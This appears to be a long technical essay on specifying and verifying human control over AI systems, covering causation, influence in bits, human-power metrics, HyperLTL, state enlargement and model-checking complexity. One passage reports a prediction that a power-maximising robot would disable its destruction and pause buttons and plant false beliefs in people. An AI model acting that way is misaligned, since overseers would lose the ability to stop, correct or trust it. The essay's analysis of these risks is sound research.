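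Coenen, Dachselt and colleagues (2022) extended this definition to HyperLTL in *Explaining Hyperproperty Violations*. They start from a set of traces that together violate a formula, and look for a minimal set of input events whose reversal, under some contingency, would remove the violation. In their example, a system leaks secret inputs from its first two steps, and the first input preempts the second. Reversing only the first does not remove the leak, because the second then takes effect. Without contingencies, both inputs would have to be included in the cause. Under a contingency that holds a later output at its actual value, only the first input is a cause.

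When a model checker refutes "no influence" over the trams, it returns two traces with different services, and the same method could identify which votes caused the difference. Finding a cause this way adds one quantifier alternation to the check.

Actual causation is still a poor test of control. Under the contingency, we disregard a fallback that stayed idle. That is reasonable when we ask who brought something about, and it fits Frankfurt's verdict that Jones is responsible. But Black is also an idle fallback, and he is why Jones has no control. Similarly, a council that gets its way only when the AI system agrees may cause everything that happens to the trams without controlling any of it.

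### Influence in bits

The formulas give yes-or-no answers, but influence comes in degrees. In 2005 the researchers Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed to measure an agent's *empowerment* as the channel capacity from its actions to the resulting states of the world. Channel capacity is the largest average amount of information that an output can carry about an input. It uses *entropy*, which measures uncertainty in bits:

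H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x))

The capacity from a vote v to an outcome o is the largest value H(o) − H(o | v) can take as we vary how often the council votes each way. Here H(o) is the uncertainty about the outcome before we know the vote, and H(o | v) is the uncertainty that remains once we know it.

Suppose the system does the opposite of the vote 10 per cent of the time, at random. H(o) is at most 1 bit, when both outcomes are equally likely. H(o | v) is 0.1 × log₂ 10 + 0.9 × log₂ (10/9), or about 0.47 bits, so the capacity is about 0.53 bits. With no errors it would be 1 bit, and with 50 per cent errors it would be zero, because the trams would be equally likely to run after either vote.

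Capacity is a maximum over ways of voting, so a council that always votes yes has as much capacity as one that often changes its mind. The council has 1 bit of capacity with the obedient system and none with the unresponsive system, even when the two systems have identical histories.

However, zero capacity does not always mean zero dependence. Suppose one system ignores the vote and flips a coin to decide whether the trams run. A second system flips a coin to decide whether to obey the vote or do the opposite. Both run the trams half the time after either vote, so both have zero capacity. But humans do not control the coin flip, so it belongs to e. When we hold it fixed, the second system responds to every change of vote, and it even satisfies "influence everywhere". The council still cannot use its votes to get what it wants, because it does not know how the coin will land.

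Chaotic systems raise the same problem on a larger scale. If a tiny disturbance can eventually change the weather, then a council member's cough may determine whether a storm stops the trams ten years later. Almost every outcome would then depend on human behaviour in ways nobody could foresee, and e could hold little fixed. Counterfactual dependence is therefore not sufficient for control, though it may be necessary.

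### Why bounds on influence can need many traces

Security researchers study the same kind of quantity but want to keep it low. *Quantitative information flow* measures how much a program's public output reveals about a secret. Yasuoka and Terauchi compare two programs in which the password has four equally likely values. One reports whether a guess is correct and leaks about 0.81 bits on average, while the other prints the password and leaks 2 bits. Both programs violate noninterference, which does not distinguish between them.

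For a deterministic system, capacity is log₂ of the number of different outcomes that people's choices can produce while everything else stays the same. Refuting "at most n bits" therefore requires 2ⁿ + 1 traces with different outcomes. Clarkson and colleagues write such a bound as a HyperLTL formula that quantifies over 2ⁿ + 1 traces, which is 3 traces for one bit and 1,025 for ten. For any fixed n, the bound is a k-safety property with k = 2ⁿ + 1. But if n is part of the input, no fixed k is enough. Yasuoka and Terauchi (2011) proved this for channel capacity and several entropy-based measures in *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow*.

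A guarantee of retained influence needs a lower bound instead. In a deterministic system, finding 2ⁿ traces with the same external events and different outcomes is enough to confirm a capacity of at least n bits. This extends the search for a single pair in "influence somewhere". However, if we assume that all inputs are equally likely and measure the average reduction in uncertainty, as in the password example, no finite set of runs can confirm a lower bound, as Yasuoka and Terauchi (2012) showed. Further inputs that all lead to the same outcome might bring the average down.

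Some specifications would need both a lower and an upper bound on influence, for example to ensure that an official has some influence over a budget but not too much. *Hyper Hoare Logic* (2023) presents a method for proving such conditions about programs. It notes that an upper bound on the number of possible outputs is a hypersafety property, but that a lower and an upper bound together are not.

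These classifications cover deterministic programs. The tram system with a 10 per cent error rate is random, and its 0.53 bits depend on the probability of each trace as well as on which traces exist. HyperLTL cannot express probabilities, so a specification with a bound that depends on them needs a more expressive language.

### Counting the goals people can reach

Capacity also does not measure whether people know how to use their influence. If a system does the opposite of the vote 90 per cent of the time, the capacity is again 0.53 bits. A council that knows this can vote for the opposite of what it wants and get what it wants 90 per cent of the time, while a council that does not know it succeeds only 10 per cent of the time.

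Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure power by the goals that people can reach. A goal g is a set of world states. V(g) is the probability that a person reaches g if she pursues it, given the AI system's actual policy and a model of her habits, beliefs and mistakes. Her power in bits is

W = log₂ Σ_g V(g)^ζ

The sum covers every goal she might have, so the AI system never needs to guess which one she has. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours goals she can reach reliably. Someone who can reach any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) suggest ζ = 2 and derive the sum, the power law and the logarithm from axioms, for example that adding an unreachable goal changes nothing and that power adds up across independent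 activities.

If the council's two possible goals are that night trams run and that they do not, the measures compare as follows:

| System | Does a different vote change the outcome, with chance events fixed? | Capacity (bits) | Power W (bits, ζ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys every vote | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Reverses 10% of votes | Yes | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Reverses 90% of votes, council unaware | Yes | 0.53 | −5.6 |
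| Always runs the trams | No | 0 | 0 |
| Flips a coin to decide on the trams | No | 0 | −1 |
| Flips a coin to obey or reverse the vote | Yes | 0 | −1 |

A system that always runs the trams scores higher than one that flips a coin because it makes one of the two goals certain, even though the council has no influence in either case. W therefore combines influence with reliability. W also depends on the system's policy, so in a month with a "yes" vote and running trams, it is 1 bit if the system is obedient and 0 if it is unresponsive.

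An AI system that maximised the sum of everyone's power might concentrate it in a few hands. In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham combine the individual values W_h into

P = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ W_h)

where a larger ξ gives more protection to people with little power. Suppose everyone has one binary choice, worth 1 bit, and one person loses hers. No gain for k other people can make up for this if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ = 1, that protects her against gains for one other person. To protect her against gains for 1,000 others, ξ must be about 10.

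Heitzig and Potham also worked out that an AI system pursuing such an objective would limit the number of options it offers people, because people make more mistakes when they have more to choose from. In their model, the best number of options is (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how accurately people choose. For β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is about 19.

The system would also ask people to confirm their orders, which reduces unintended influence. Suppose a person gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time and discounts success by a factor of 0.99 for each step of delay. If the system acts on her first order, her discounted chance of getting what she wants is 0.891. If it asks for one confirmation, and starts again whenever she fails to confirm, that figure rises to 0.964. With two confirmations it falls to 0.958, so the system asks for only one.

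In the experiment, a simulated robot shared a small grid with a simulated human, and a locked door blocked the human's way. The robot received no information about where the human wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour in a tiny world with one human. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to break the approach and for tests in large environments with real people.

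Heitzig and Potham predict some behaviour that looks like a loss of control. The robot would usually disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help. If it considered itself very helpful, it might even disable its pause button. It might also give people false beliefs about one another when this helped them coordinate. They leave open whether such behaviour is undesirable, since it occurs only when it increases human power by their measure. But W treats stopping the AI system as one goal among many, so making other goals achievable can outweigh losing the ability to stop it. If control over the AI system itself matters, a specification has to protect it separately.

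They do suggest making people less dependent on the system by having it assume that at any time it might, with some small probability, start acting at random or minimising human power. This resembles Pettit's demand that people's freedom not depend on someone else's continued goodwill.

### Influence that changing one choice does not reveal

So far, the council has acted as a single person. Suppose instead that it has five members and all of them vote yes. None of them could have changed the result alone, so changing one vote at a time would show no influence. The formulas avoid this mistake because π′ may differ from π in any number of human choices. Under the definition of actual causation, any three votes together are a cause, since reversing three would have changed the result and reversing two would not.

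Redundancy can also involve different groups. Suppose that if the council ended the night tram service, residents would hold a referendum and restore it. The service then does not depend on the council's vote, but people still control it, because the council and the residents could end it together. A world model that treats the residents' reaction as automatic would wrongly imply that nobody has any influence.

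Whether each individual has a fair share of influence is a further question. Pettit discusses a criterion by the philosopher Niko Kolodny, under which people have equal influence if their votes are equally likely to be decisive, assuming that every pattern of other votes is equally likely. On a council of five, a vote is decisive if the other four split evenly, which happens in 6 of 16 patterns, or 37.5 per cent. The criterion gives every member this figure even if three members always vote together, in which case the other two are never decisive. Kolodny calls the assumption about voting patterns unrealistic.

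People sometimes want an outcome not to depend on a certain choice. Pettit proposes that citizens who dislike a public decision, such as one to build a prison near their homes, should have good reason to regard it as "just tough luck". The decision can pass this test even if the authorities were hostile to those citizens, as long as the proper procedure would have led to the same result without the hostility. This test also compares the actual trace with an alternative one, but it requires the two outcomes to be the same. A specification for human control may therefore need to combine influence for some people's choices with noninterference for others, such as a hostile official's.

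## Whether a richer state makes loss of control a state property again

Each example so far depends on a fact that the world state leaves out. The two societies with an influence index of 0.49 have different pasts, the first city has signed a contract, and the two tram systems follow different policies. If the modeller adds the missing fact as a variable, the two cases become different states, and a state predicate can hold in one but not the other. A defender of forbidden states can therefore reply that the states in these examples just had too few variables.

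This objection is serious because computer scientists have general methods for adding what is missing to the state. Together, these methods cover trace properties, lock-in and comparisons between traces.

### Recording the past

Adding one variable to the state, the highest value M that the influence index I has reached so far, turns the 30 per cent limit on cumulative loss into the state predicate I ≥ 0.7 × M. In year 35, the state (I, M) is (0.49, 1.00) for the declining society and (0.49, 0.49) for the recovering society, so only the declining society violates the limit.

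M is a *history variable*, which records the past and affects nothing else. Lamport and Merz (2017), in *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+*, explain that adding such a variable does not change which behaviours a description allows. Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, used history variables to prove that a detailed description of a system correctly implements a more abstract one. It is convenient to prove this by matching each detailed state with an abstract state, because one can then reason about states and single steps instead of whole sequences. Sometimes no such matching exists. For example, the abstract description may contain a complete clock reading but display only its last binary digit, while the detailed one alternates between 0 and 1 without recording the time. Abadi and Lamport proved that, under three technical conditions, adding suitable variables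 to the detailed description always makes a matching possible.

For safety properties in general, one can run a small automaton alongside the model. The automaton reads each state and switches permanently to "violated" when the bad thing happens. The rule against sending messages after reading a secret file needs only three memory states: "not yet read", "read" and "violated". The rule then becomes the invariant that the automaton is never in "violated".

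If no small record is enough, the state can contain the entire history. Carroll and colleagues use such states to prove that an ordinary reward function can express any way of scoring trajectories of a fixed length. The reward is zero until the last step, when the state contains the whole trajectory and the reward equals that trajectory's score. But a list of such states is a list of histories, and no state occurs twice on a trace.

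History variables cannot turn a liveness property into an invariant, because no finite history violates such a property. Adding a deadline solves this, since "the button works within ten steps" is a safety property and needs only a counter. If the model has finitely many states, the verifier can also work without a deadline. A trace on which the good thing never happens must eventually revisit a state, so the verifier can store a copy of an earlier state and check whether the trace returns to it before the good thing happens.

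### Labelling states by what can follow

Lock-in does not even require extra variables if the model's transitions stay the same. To find the states from which p is reachable, a program works backwards:

1. Label every state where p holds.
2. Label every state from which some step leads to a labelled state.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds nothing new.

The states without a label are exactly those locked in with respect to p. AG EF p then becomes the invariant that the system reaches only labelled states. The method also works for ⟨⟨H⟩⟩ F p, which requires that a group H can bring about p whatever everyone else does. In that case, the program labels a state only if H has a choice there that leads to a labelled state however the others act.

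In the water tank example, p means that the level is 1. If the AI fills the tank when the level is below 2 and otherwise holds, the program labels the four states whose level is 0 or 1, and the other four are locked in. If the AI instead drains the tank at levels 2 and 3, the program labels all eight states, so none is locked in. Whether (2, connected) is locked in therefore depends on the policy.

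The defender of forbidden states can add the policy to the state as another variable. One list of forbidden states then covers both policies, but the number of possible states grows from eight to 16. Covering every policy that picks one of the four actions based on the current state requires 4⁸ = 65,536 policies and 8 × 65,536 = 524,288 combined states.

Some extra variables, however, change the answer. Abadi and Lamport also introduced the *prophecy variable*, the time-reversed counterpart of a history variable, which moves a later choice to an earlier point. In their example, two systems each display ten random values. One chooses all ten before showing any, and the other chooses each value as it shows it. An observer cannot tell them apart, and a prophecy variable lets a proof treat the second system as if it also chose all ten values in advance.

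Suppose the modeller gives the second city a variable that records, from the day the consultation opens, whether the city will build a bridge or a tunnel. The public records stay the same, but each consultation state now leads to only one outcome. The labelling program would therefore report a lock-in, even though no official has signed anything. History variables cannot create this error, because they never restrict what happens next.

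A state can contain too much detail to be useful for defining human control. If a state describes everything, including everyone's brain, and the world's laws are deterministic, then each state has exactly one future. EF p then means the same as F p, and the future that happens is the only one that was ever open. A definition of human control needs a model that leaves people's later choices open, even if a complete description of the world would determine them.

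### Running copies side by side

Running k copies of a system together, a method called *self-composition*, reduces k-safety to ordinary safety. In *Secure information flow by self-composition*, Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2011) combine a program with a renamed copy of itself, so that standard tools for checking one program can check a property of two executions.

For "no influence" over the trams, a combined state contains one state of the town from π, one from π′, and one bit that records whether the storms have matched so far. A combined state is forbidden if the storms have always matched but the services differ. The two copies need not take their steps at the same time. How their steps are interleaved affects how hard the check is, so *Property Directed Self Composition* (2019) presents an algorithm that searches for an interleaving suited to the property.

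Self-composition makes "no influence" an invariant of pairs of states. In a month with a "yes" vote and running trams, the obedient town and the unresponsive town are in the same state. They differ in whether that state can be paired with one from a month that never happened, in which the council voted no and the trams stopped. The objection succeeds here only if "state" can mean a pair of states from two different courses of events, and no single moment in the world is such a pair.

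People who want to keep their influence also need the opposite of this invariant, because "influence somewhere" requires that the system can reach one of the forbidden pairs. A verifier can check this by labelling again, this time working backwards through pairs of states.

### Tracking every possible partner

A single extra copy is not enough for conditions of the form "for every trace there is another trace", because the verifier cannot determine in advance which partner trace will keep matching. It can instead use the *subset construction*, which tracks the set of all states that a matching partner could be in.

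Suppose that a council which has had night trams for two months in a row always votes against them in the third, unless the AI system lobbies its members. In other months, the council may vote either way without lobbying. The trams follow the vote, and the model can start with zero, one or two months of night trams already behind it. We want to know whether every sequence of services could also have come about without lobbying:

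∀π. ∃π′. G (¬lobby_π′ ∧ (o_π ↔ o_π′))

The verifier follows π and keeps the set of possible counts of consecutive tram months for a council that nobody lobbied. At the start, this set is {0, 1, 2}. After a month with night trams it is {1, 2}, because a council with a count of 2 would have voted no. After a second such month it is {2}, and after a third it is empty. No unlobbied council could have produced these three months, so the formula is false. "The set is not empty" is a state predicate of the enlarged state, and the formula holds exactly when this predicate is an invariant.

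Three counts form only eight possible sets, but N states form 2ᴺ. "Influence everywhere" also needs such sets, because it requires an alternative to every trace at every point. Each further quantifier alternation can require another exponential increase in the number of states.

Finkbeiner describes a method that needs less computation and treats the formula as a game. One player builds π step by step, and the other tries to build a matching π′. The method tracks one partner instead of a set, but the second player may lose even though a partner exists, because she has to choose each step without knowing how π continues. Adding prophecy variables solves this problem by giving her information about the rest of π. These variables don't change whether the formula holds, because that depends only on which traces exist.

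### How large the state becomes

Suppose a world model has 20 yes-or-no variables, which is very few for a model of an economy or a government. The numbers of possible enlarged states are:

| Condition | What the enlarged state contains | Possible states |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | One world state | 2²⁰, about a million |
| Limit on cumulative loss | One world state and the highest of 100 index levels so far | About 100 million |
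| Lock-in, transitions fixed | One world state | About a million |
| No influence | Two world states and one bit | About 2 × 10¹² |
| At most ten bits of influence | 1,025 world states | 2 to the power of 20,500 |
| "For every trace there is a trace" | One world state and a set of world states | 2 to the power of 1,048,596 |
| Lock-in under any policy with four actions | One world state and a policy | 2 to the power of 2,097,172 |

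A computer that checks a billion states per second would need a millisecond for a million world states and about 18 minutes for the 10¹² pairs of them. It could never check all the sets of world states, because their number has 315,653 digits. These figures are upper limits, and a verifier may need to examine only a small fraction of the states.

Size alone does not refute the objection, since all these numbers are finite. In principle, a verifier can use the constructions to reduce each condition to a question about individual enlarged states. However, the resulting list of states may be correct only for the model used to compute it.

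### One environment or all environments

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves a result of this kind for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a numerical reward. An ordinary reward R(s, a) depends on the current state s and the action a. Skalse and Abate contrast this with what they call *modal* tasks, which concern what is possible and not only what happens, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state".

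Let the *transition function* τ give the probabilities of the next state for each state and action. A modal reward R◇(s, a, τ) may depend on τ as well as on s and a. For example, it might be 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering a state from which the start is unreachable. Two rewards agree under τ if they rank all policies in the same order there. The theorem has two parts:

- For any modal reward and any fixed τ, there is an ordinary reward that agrees with it under τ.
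- Unless the modal reward is *vacuous*, no single ordinary reward agrees with it under every τ.

Fixing τ and defining R(s, a) as R◇(s, a, τ) proves the first part, because the two rewards are then equal and so rank policies identically. The second part follows from the definition of "vacuous". A modal reward is vacuous if some single ordinary reward agrees with it under every τ. The theorem therefore matters only if natural modal rewards are not vacuous, and a small example shows that this one is not.

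A robot starts in a corridor. It can stay there or enter a room, and in the room it can wait or try the door. In the first building, trying the door takes the robot back to the corridor. In the second, the door locks behind it for good. The modal reward is −1 for each step in a place from which the corridor is unreachable, and 0 otherwise. Compare two policies:

| Policy | Modal score in the first building | Modal score in the second building |
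|---|---|---|
| Stay in the corridor forever | 0 | 0 |
| Enter the room and wait forever | 0 | Below 0 |

Neither policy ever tries the door, so each produces the same trace in both buildings, and any ordinary reward gives it the same total in both. An ordinary reward therefore cannot rank the policies as equal in the first building and unequal in the second, so it cannot replace the modal reward. Adding the robot's history to the state would not help, because the histories are the same too.

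The argument also applies to state predicates, which assign "true" or "false" to a state, whereas a reward assigns a number. For a fixed τ, the labelling program produces a correct list of locked-in states. But the room belongs only on the second building's list, so no single list is correct for both buildings.

In Skalse and Abate's setting, the AI system is the agent, and "possible" means possible through its actions. For people who live with an AI system, the system's policy is part of the environment, so what they can still bring about depends on both how the world works and how the system responds. An update to the system therefore changes the transition function they face, even if nothing else in the world changes.

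Skalse and Abate set a strict requirement, that the rewards rank *all* policies in the same order, because training often fails to find the best policy and the reward must therefore rank the imperfect ones correctly too. If the reward only had to identify the best policy, an ordinary reward could single out any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state by penalising every other action. A verifier needs a similarly strict standard because it has to judge whatever policy it receives.

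Skalse and Abate also object that building the ordinary reward is laborious, because someone has to list every state from which the start is reachable. This requires detailed knowledge of the environment, which reinforcement learning is supposed to do without. The objection matters less for formal guarantees, which need a world model anyway, because a program can compute the list from that model. For systems without a model, Skalse and Abate sketch an untested method in which the agent also learns how well it could return to the start if it tried. Its reward depends on this estimate, which changes as the agent learns more about its environment.

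### When the policy or the world changes

If the modeller may freely add variables to the state, a list of states can define these forms of lost control for a single model with fixed transitions. But no list written in the model's original variables is correct for every past, every policy and every way the world might work. Whether a form of lost control is a state property therefore depends on which variables the world model has and what it holds fixed.

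This matters whenever someone updates an AI system. Suppose engineers certify the tank AI that drains at levels 2 and 3. They compute the list of states from which level 1 is unreachable, and it is empty. An update then makes the AI hold the water at those levels. If the engineers keep the old, empty list, the verifier will correctly prove that the new system never enters a listed state. But once the level reaches 2, the operator can never get it back to 1.

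The condition "the level is below 3" means the same thing after an update, but the engineers must prove again that it always holds. With a list of locked-in states, they must recompute the list before they prove anything. Changes outside the AI system can also make the list out of date. If a court declared the first city's secret contracts void, its residents would no longer be locked in, although the contracts would still exist.

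The modeller can avoid some of this work by adding the AI system's parameters and the rule by which training changes them as variables, much as Oberman's model includes a person's reliance on advice. One list then covers every version the rule can produce, but it goes out of date if the developers change the rule. It is safer to keep the formula AG EF p as the specification and have the verifier compute a new list for each version of the system and of the world model.

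## What verification costs for each kind of property

If engineers must repeat a proof after every update to an AI system or its world model, the amount of computation each proof takes matters. That amount depends on the size of the model and the length of the formula that specifies the property. A specification of human control might fit on a page, while a model of an economy could have more states than any computer can store. A method that scales badly with formula length may therefore still be practical, but one that scales badly with model size may not be.

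### Measuring cost by memory

Suppose a model lists its N states one by one, and a program must check whether a forbidden state is reachable. The program can guess one step at a time from the initial state until it reaches a forbidden state or has taken N steps. It stores only the current state and the number of steps taken, each of which needs about 20 bits for a million states. Problems that a guessing program can solve with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's size form the class *NL*. Real computers cannot guess, but they can solve every NL problem in *polynomial time*, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size.

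*PSPACE* is the class of problems that can be solved with memory polynomial in the input's size. A program with N bits of memory can pass through 2ᴺ configurations before repeating one, so its run may be exponentially long. *EXPSPACE* allows exponential memory, and *k-EXPSPACE* allows a tower of k exponentials, so 2-EXPSPACE allows about 2 to the power of 2ᴺ bits. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

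The table shows how the cost grows with each size while the other stays fixed:

| Condition | Example | Listed states | Formula | Model described by variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | The tank never overflows | NL | Polynomial time | PSPACE |
| LTL | No messages after reading the secret file | NL | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| CTL | Freedom from lock-in, AG EF p | NL | Polynomial time | PSPACE |
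| HyperLTL, no alternation | No influence | NL | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| HyperLTL, one alternation | Any service record could arise without lobbying | PSPACE | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE |
| HyperLTL, k alternations | | (k − 1)-EXPSPACE | k-EXPSPACE | k-EXPSPACE |

The HyperLTL entries for listed states come from Finkbeiner's survey, and 0-EXPSPACE there means PSPACE. The problems are complete for these classes, so no method can solve them with substantially less memory in the worst case.

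When the model lists its states, checking freedom from lock-in takes only logarithmic memory on a guessing program, as checking an invariant does. To refute AG EF p, the program guesses a path to some state and then confirms that no path leads from there to p. Neil Immerman and Róbert Szelepcsényi proved in the late 1980s that the second step also needs only logarithmic memory. Long CTL formulas take little time to check, because the labelling program from the last section needs only one round for each part of the formula. The bound rises only to polynomial time when the question is whether a group H can bring about p whatever everyone else does.

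The last column matters most for world models, because engineers describe a large model with variables and rules instead of listing its states. With n yes-or-no variables, they can describe 2ⁿ states. Replacing N with 2ⁿ raises every entry by one exponential. Memory logarithmic in N becomes linear in n, which is within PSPACE, and memory polynomial in N becomes exponential in n, which is EXPSPACE.

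HyperCTL\* allows quantifiers after temporal operators, which can make verification harder. Clarkson and colleagues proved bounds of the same form for it, except that a temporal operator such as G or U counts as a further alternation if there is a quantifier inside it. If the number of alternations is unlimited, no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the complexity. Fortin, Kuijer and colleagues (2025) note in *HyperLTL Satisfiability Is Highly Undecidable, HyperCTL\* Is Even Harder* that this is true even for a fixed model. The model in Clarkson and colleagues' hardness proof has only two states, so even a tiny model can be extremely hard to check if the formula is complicated enough.

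### The price of lasting influence

"No influence" over the night trams has no quantifier alternation. A program can refute it by guessing two traces at once and storing one state of each. "Influence somewhere" is its negation and is equally hard to check.

Checking an upper limit of ten bits on people's influence is also in NL, because a nondeterministic program can guess 1,025 traces side by side. For a million states, it has to store about 20,500 bits, less than three kilobytes. A real computer, however, may have to search an enormous number of combinations of 1,025 states. Its running time is polynomial in N, but the exponent may be around 1,025.

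"Influence everywhere" is harder to check. A violation is a trace with a point after which no alternative with the same storms ever leads to a different service. A program can guess the trace and the point, but to confirm that every alternative fails, it must track all the states the alternatives could have reached. This takes one bit per state of the model, so the check is in PSPACE. Clarkson and colleagues' general bound is looser here, allowing exponential memory, because the formula has an alternation and a quantifier inside G.

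The check does need that much memory in the worst case. A modeller can construct a town where the sequence of storms encodes the steps of a long computation, and where people can start a night service only by pointing out a mistake in that computation. They lose their influence exactly when the storms encode a computation without mistakes. To find out whether this can happen, the verifier has to solve an arbitrary PSPACE problem.

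A deadline makes the check much easier. If the alternative service must differ within 12 months, the verifier compares the 12-month continuations of each reachable state with one another, which requires storing a fixed number of states. The check is then back in NL for listed states, and in PSPACE for a model described by variables. The running time can still grow exponentially with the length of the deadline, so the check is more practical for short deadlines, such as a year of monthly votes.

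### Where the standard algorithm explodes

The standard algorithm for HyperLTL removes one quantifier at a time, starting with the innermost. The lobbying condition on the tram council shows how it works:

∀π. ∃π′. G (¬lobby_π′ ∧ (o_π ↔ o_π′))

1. **Translate the part without quantifiers into an automaton.** The automaton reads π and π′ together, one month at a time. In general it is a *Büchi automaton*, which accepts an infinite input if some run visits an accepting state infinitely often. One state is enough here. The automaton stays in it as long as nobody lobbies on π′ and both traces have the same service.
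2. **Remove π′ by projection.** The program combines the automaton with the model and hides π′. The new automaton reads only π and guesses a matching π′ as it goes. Each of its states pairs a state of the model with a state of the old automaton, so the two sizes multiply. For the council, three states remain, one for each possible count of consecutive months with trams.
3. **Complement the result.** "Every π has a partner" means that no π lacks one. The program therefore needs an automaton that accepts π exactly when every guess for π′ fails. For the council, the subset construction from the last section provides one with at most eight states.
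4. **Combine the complement with the model and look for a trace it accepts.** Such a trace is a counterexample. Here, it starts with three consecutive months of night trams.

The third step causes the rapid growth in size. N states form 2ᴺ sets, and for Büchi automata in general the complement needs more than these sets, because it must also track which guesses keep returning to accepting states. Its size can grow as fast as N factorial. For N = 20, 2ᴺ is about a million, while N factorial is about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. With another alternation, the program has to complement an automaton that has already grown this way, which produces the towers of exponentials.

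*AutoHyper* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2023) avoids the last complementation by checking whether the automaton from the second step accepts every trace of the model. Programs for this *language inclusion* problem can build the complement piece by piece and stop as soon as they find a counterexample. This often helps in practice, but not in the worst case.

### Checking up to a bound

*Bounded model checking* looks only at the first d steps. For LTL, it encodes whether some trace violates the LTL formula within d steps as a Boolean formula, and a *SAT solver* searches for values of the variables that make the Boolean formula true. *Bounded Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (Hsu, Sánchez and Bonakdarpour, 2020) extended this method to HyperLTL. The trace quantifiers become quantifiers over the variables, for example "for all values of the variables that describe π, there are values of the variables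 that describe π′". The result is a *quantified Boolean formula*, or QBF.

The solver also needs an assumption about what happens after step d. Under a pessimistic assumption, a positive answer proves that the condition holds, and under an optimistic one, a negative answer proves that it fails. Beutner and Finkbeiner point out that, unless the system stops within d steps, a solver using the pessimistic assumption cannot prove conditions such as generalised noninterference, which require two traces to agree forever.

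Bounded tools leave a serious gap for formal guarantees. They are good at finding counterexamples, which is what a developer looking for bugs needs, but a guarantee of safety requires showing that no counterexample exists.

### Tools and running times

Clarkson and colleagues' 2014 prototype could check models of up to about ten states, in ten seconds or less. According to Beutner and Finkbeiner, the later tool MCHyper could handle circuits with thousands of latches when the formula had no alternation. A latch stores one bit, so the number of conceivable states of such a circuit has hundreds of digits or more. But MCHyper needed human help with alternations, such as a hand-written rule for choosing π′. AutoHyper was the first implemented tool that could check any HyperLTL formula on a finite model without such help, given enough time and memory.

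In *OmegaHyper*, Pacheco (2026) rebuilt AutoHyper and compared six tools on 120 published benchmarks, using a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory and a limit of 1,000 seconds per run. AutoHyper took 318 seconds to find a robust route for a robot on a 60-by-60 grid, while OmegaHyper took 1.1 seconds. The latest version of the bounded checker from *HyperQB* (Hsu, Rabizadeh and colleagues, 2021) took 366 seconds.

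Much of the improvement comes from avoiding states that differ only in variables that never change. In one benchmark, a program compares a secret three-bit PIN with a changing number. Listing every combination of values gives 9,342 states. OmegaHyper keeps the PIN and the choice of which process runs next out of the states, which leaves 731. Merging states that behave alike reduces these to 606. With a four-bit PIN, AutoHyper ran out of time, while OmegaHyper found the leak in 3.1 seconds.

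Another benchmark shows how quickly the difficulty grows. Macedo and Pacheco (2025), in *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models*, describe a system for managing conference submissions. One reviewer must not learn anything about the reviews of articles assigned only to others. The condition is generalised noninterference, whose prefix is ∀∀∃. It holds if the editor's decision about an article depends only on that article's reviews, but fails if the editor can also use reviews of other articles. Pacheco's results for related models include these:

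| Conference | Editor uses | Condition holds? | Combined states | OmegaHyper | Best bounded tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 reviewers, 2 articles | Reviews of any article | No | About 10¹⁵ | 729 s | 0.5 s |
| 3 reviewers, 3 articles | Reviews of any article | No | About 10²⁸ | No answer | 1.7 s |
| 2 reviewers, 2 articles | That article's reviews | Yes | About 10¹⁴ | 84 s | No answer |
| 3 reviewers, 3 articles | That article's reviews | Yes | About 10²⁶ | No answer | No answer |

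The combined states come from three copies of the system, one for each quantified trace, so 10²⁶ combined states means several hundred million per copy. Even a conference with three reviewers and three articles was therefore too large for every tool when the condition held. When the condition failed, HyperLasso, a bounded tool that searches for counterexamples ending in a loop, found one in under two seconds.

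OmegaHyper solved 113 of the 120 benchmarks, including 37 that none of the bounded tools could solve. Of these 37, 34 required a proof that no counterexample or example exists. Bounded tools solved four that OmegaHyper could not, all with short counterexamples or examples in very large models. No tool solved the remaining three.

The comparison provides little evidence about formulas with several alternations, because only two of the 120 benchmarks have more than one. OmegaHyper solved the larger of these, with about 10¹⁰ combined states, in 0.8 seconds. The exponential growth in computation is a worst case, and particular models can be much easier. But a world model that describes how people influence an economy would presumably be far larger than a model of a conference with nine possible reviews, so engineers would have to simplify it drastically before using such tools.

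### Problems that no program can solve in general

Checking a HyperLTL or HyperCTL\* formula against a finite model is *decidable*, meaning that some program always finishes with the right answer. Several related problems are undecidable.

A formula is *satisfiable* if some set of traces meets it. An engineer might check this before anyone builds a world model, to find out whether a specification contradicts itself. According to Finkbeiner's survey, the problem is in PSPACE for formulas without quantifier alternation and in EXPSPACE when all existential quantifiers come first. It is undecidable for the ∀∃ formulas typical of retained influence. Fortin and colleagues proved that no program can list all the satisfiable HyperLTL formulas, or all the unsatisfiable ones. A program can try larger and larger finite models and may find one that works. If it keeps failing, the engineer can't tell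 whether the specification is contradictory or the search hasn't gone far enough.

*Synthesis* means constructing a policy that satisfies the specification. It is undecidable even for some formulas with two universal quantifiers, because the verifier may have to coordinate parts of a system when one part must act without information that another has. Synthesis becomes decidable if the verifier either limits the size of the policy or starts from a given system and only removes some of its options.

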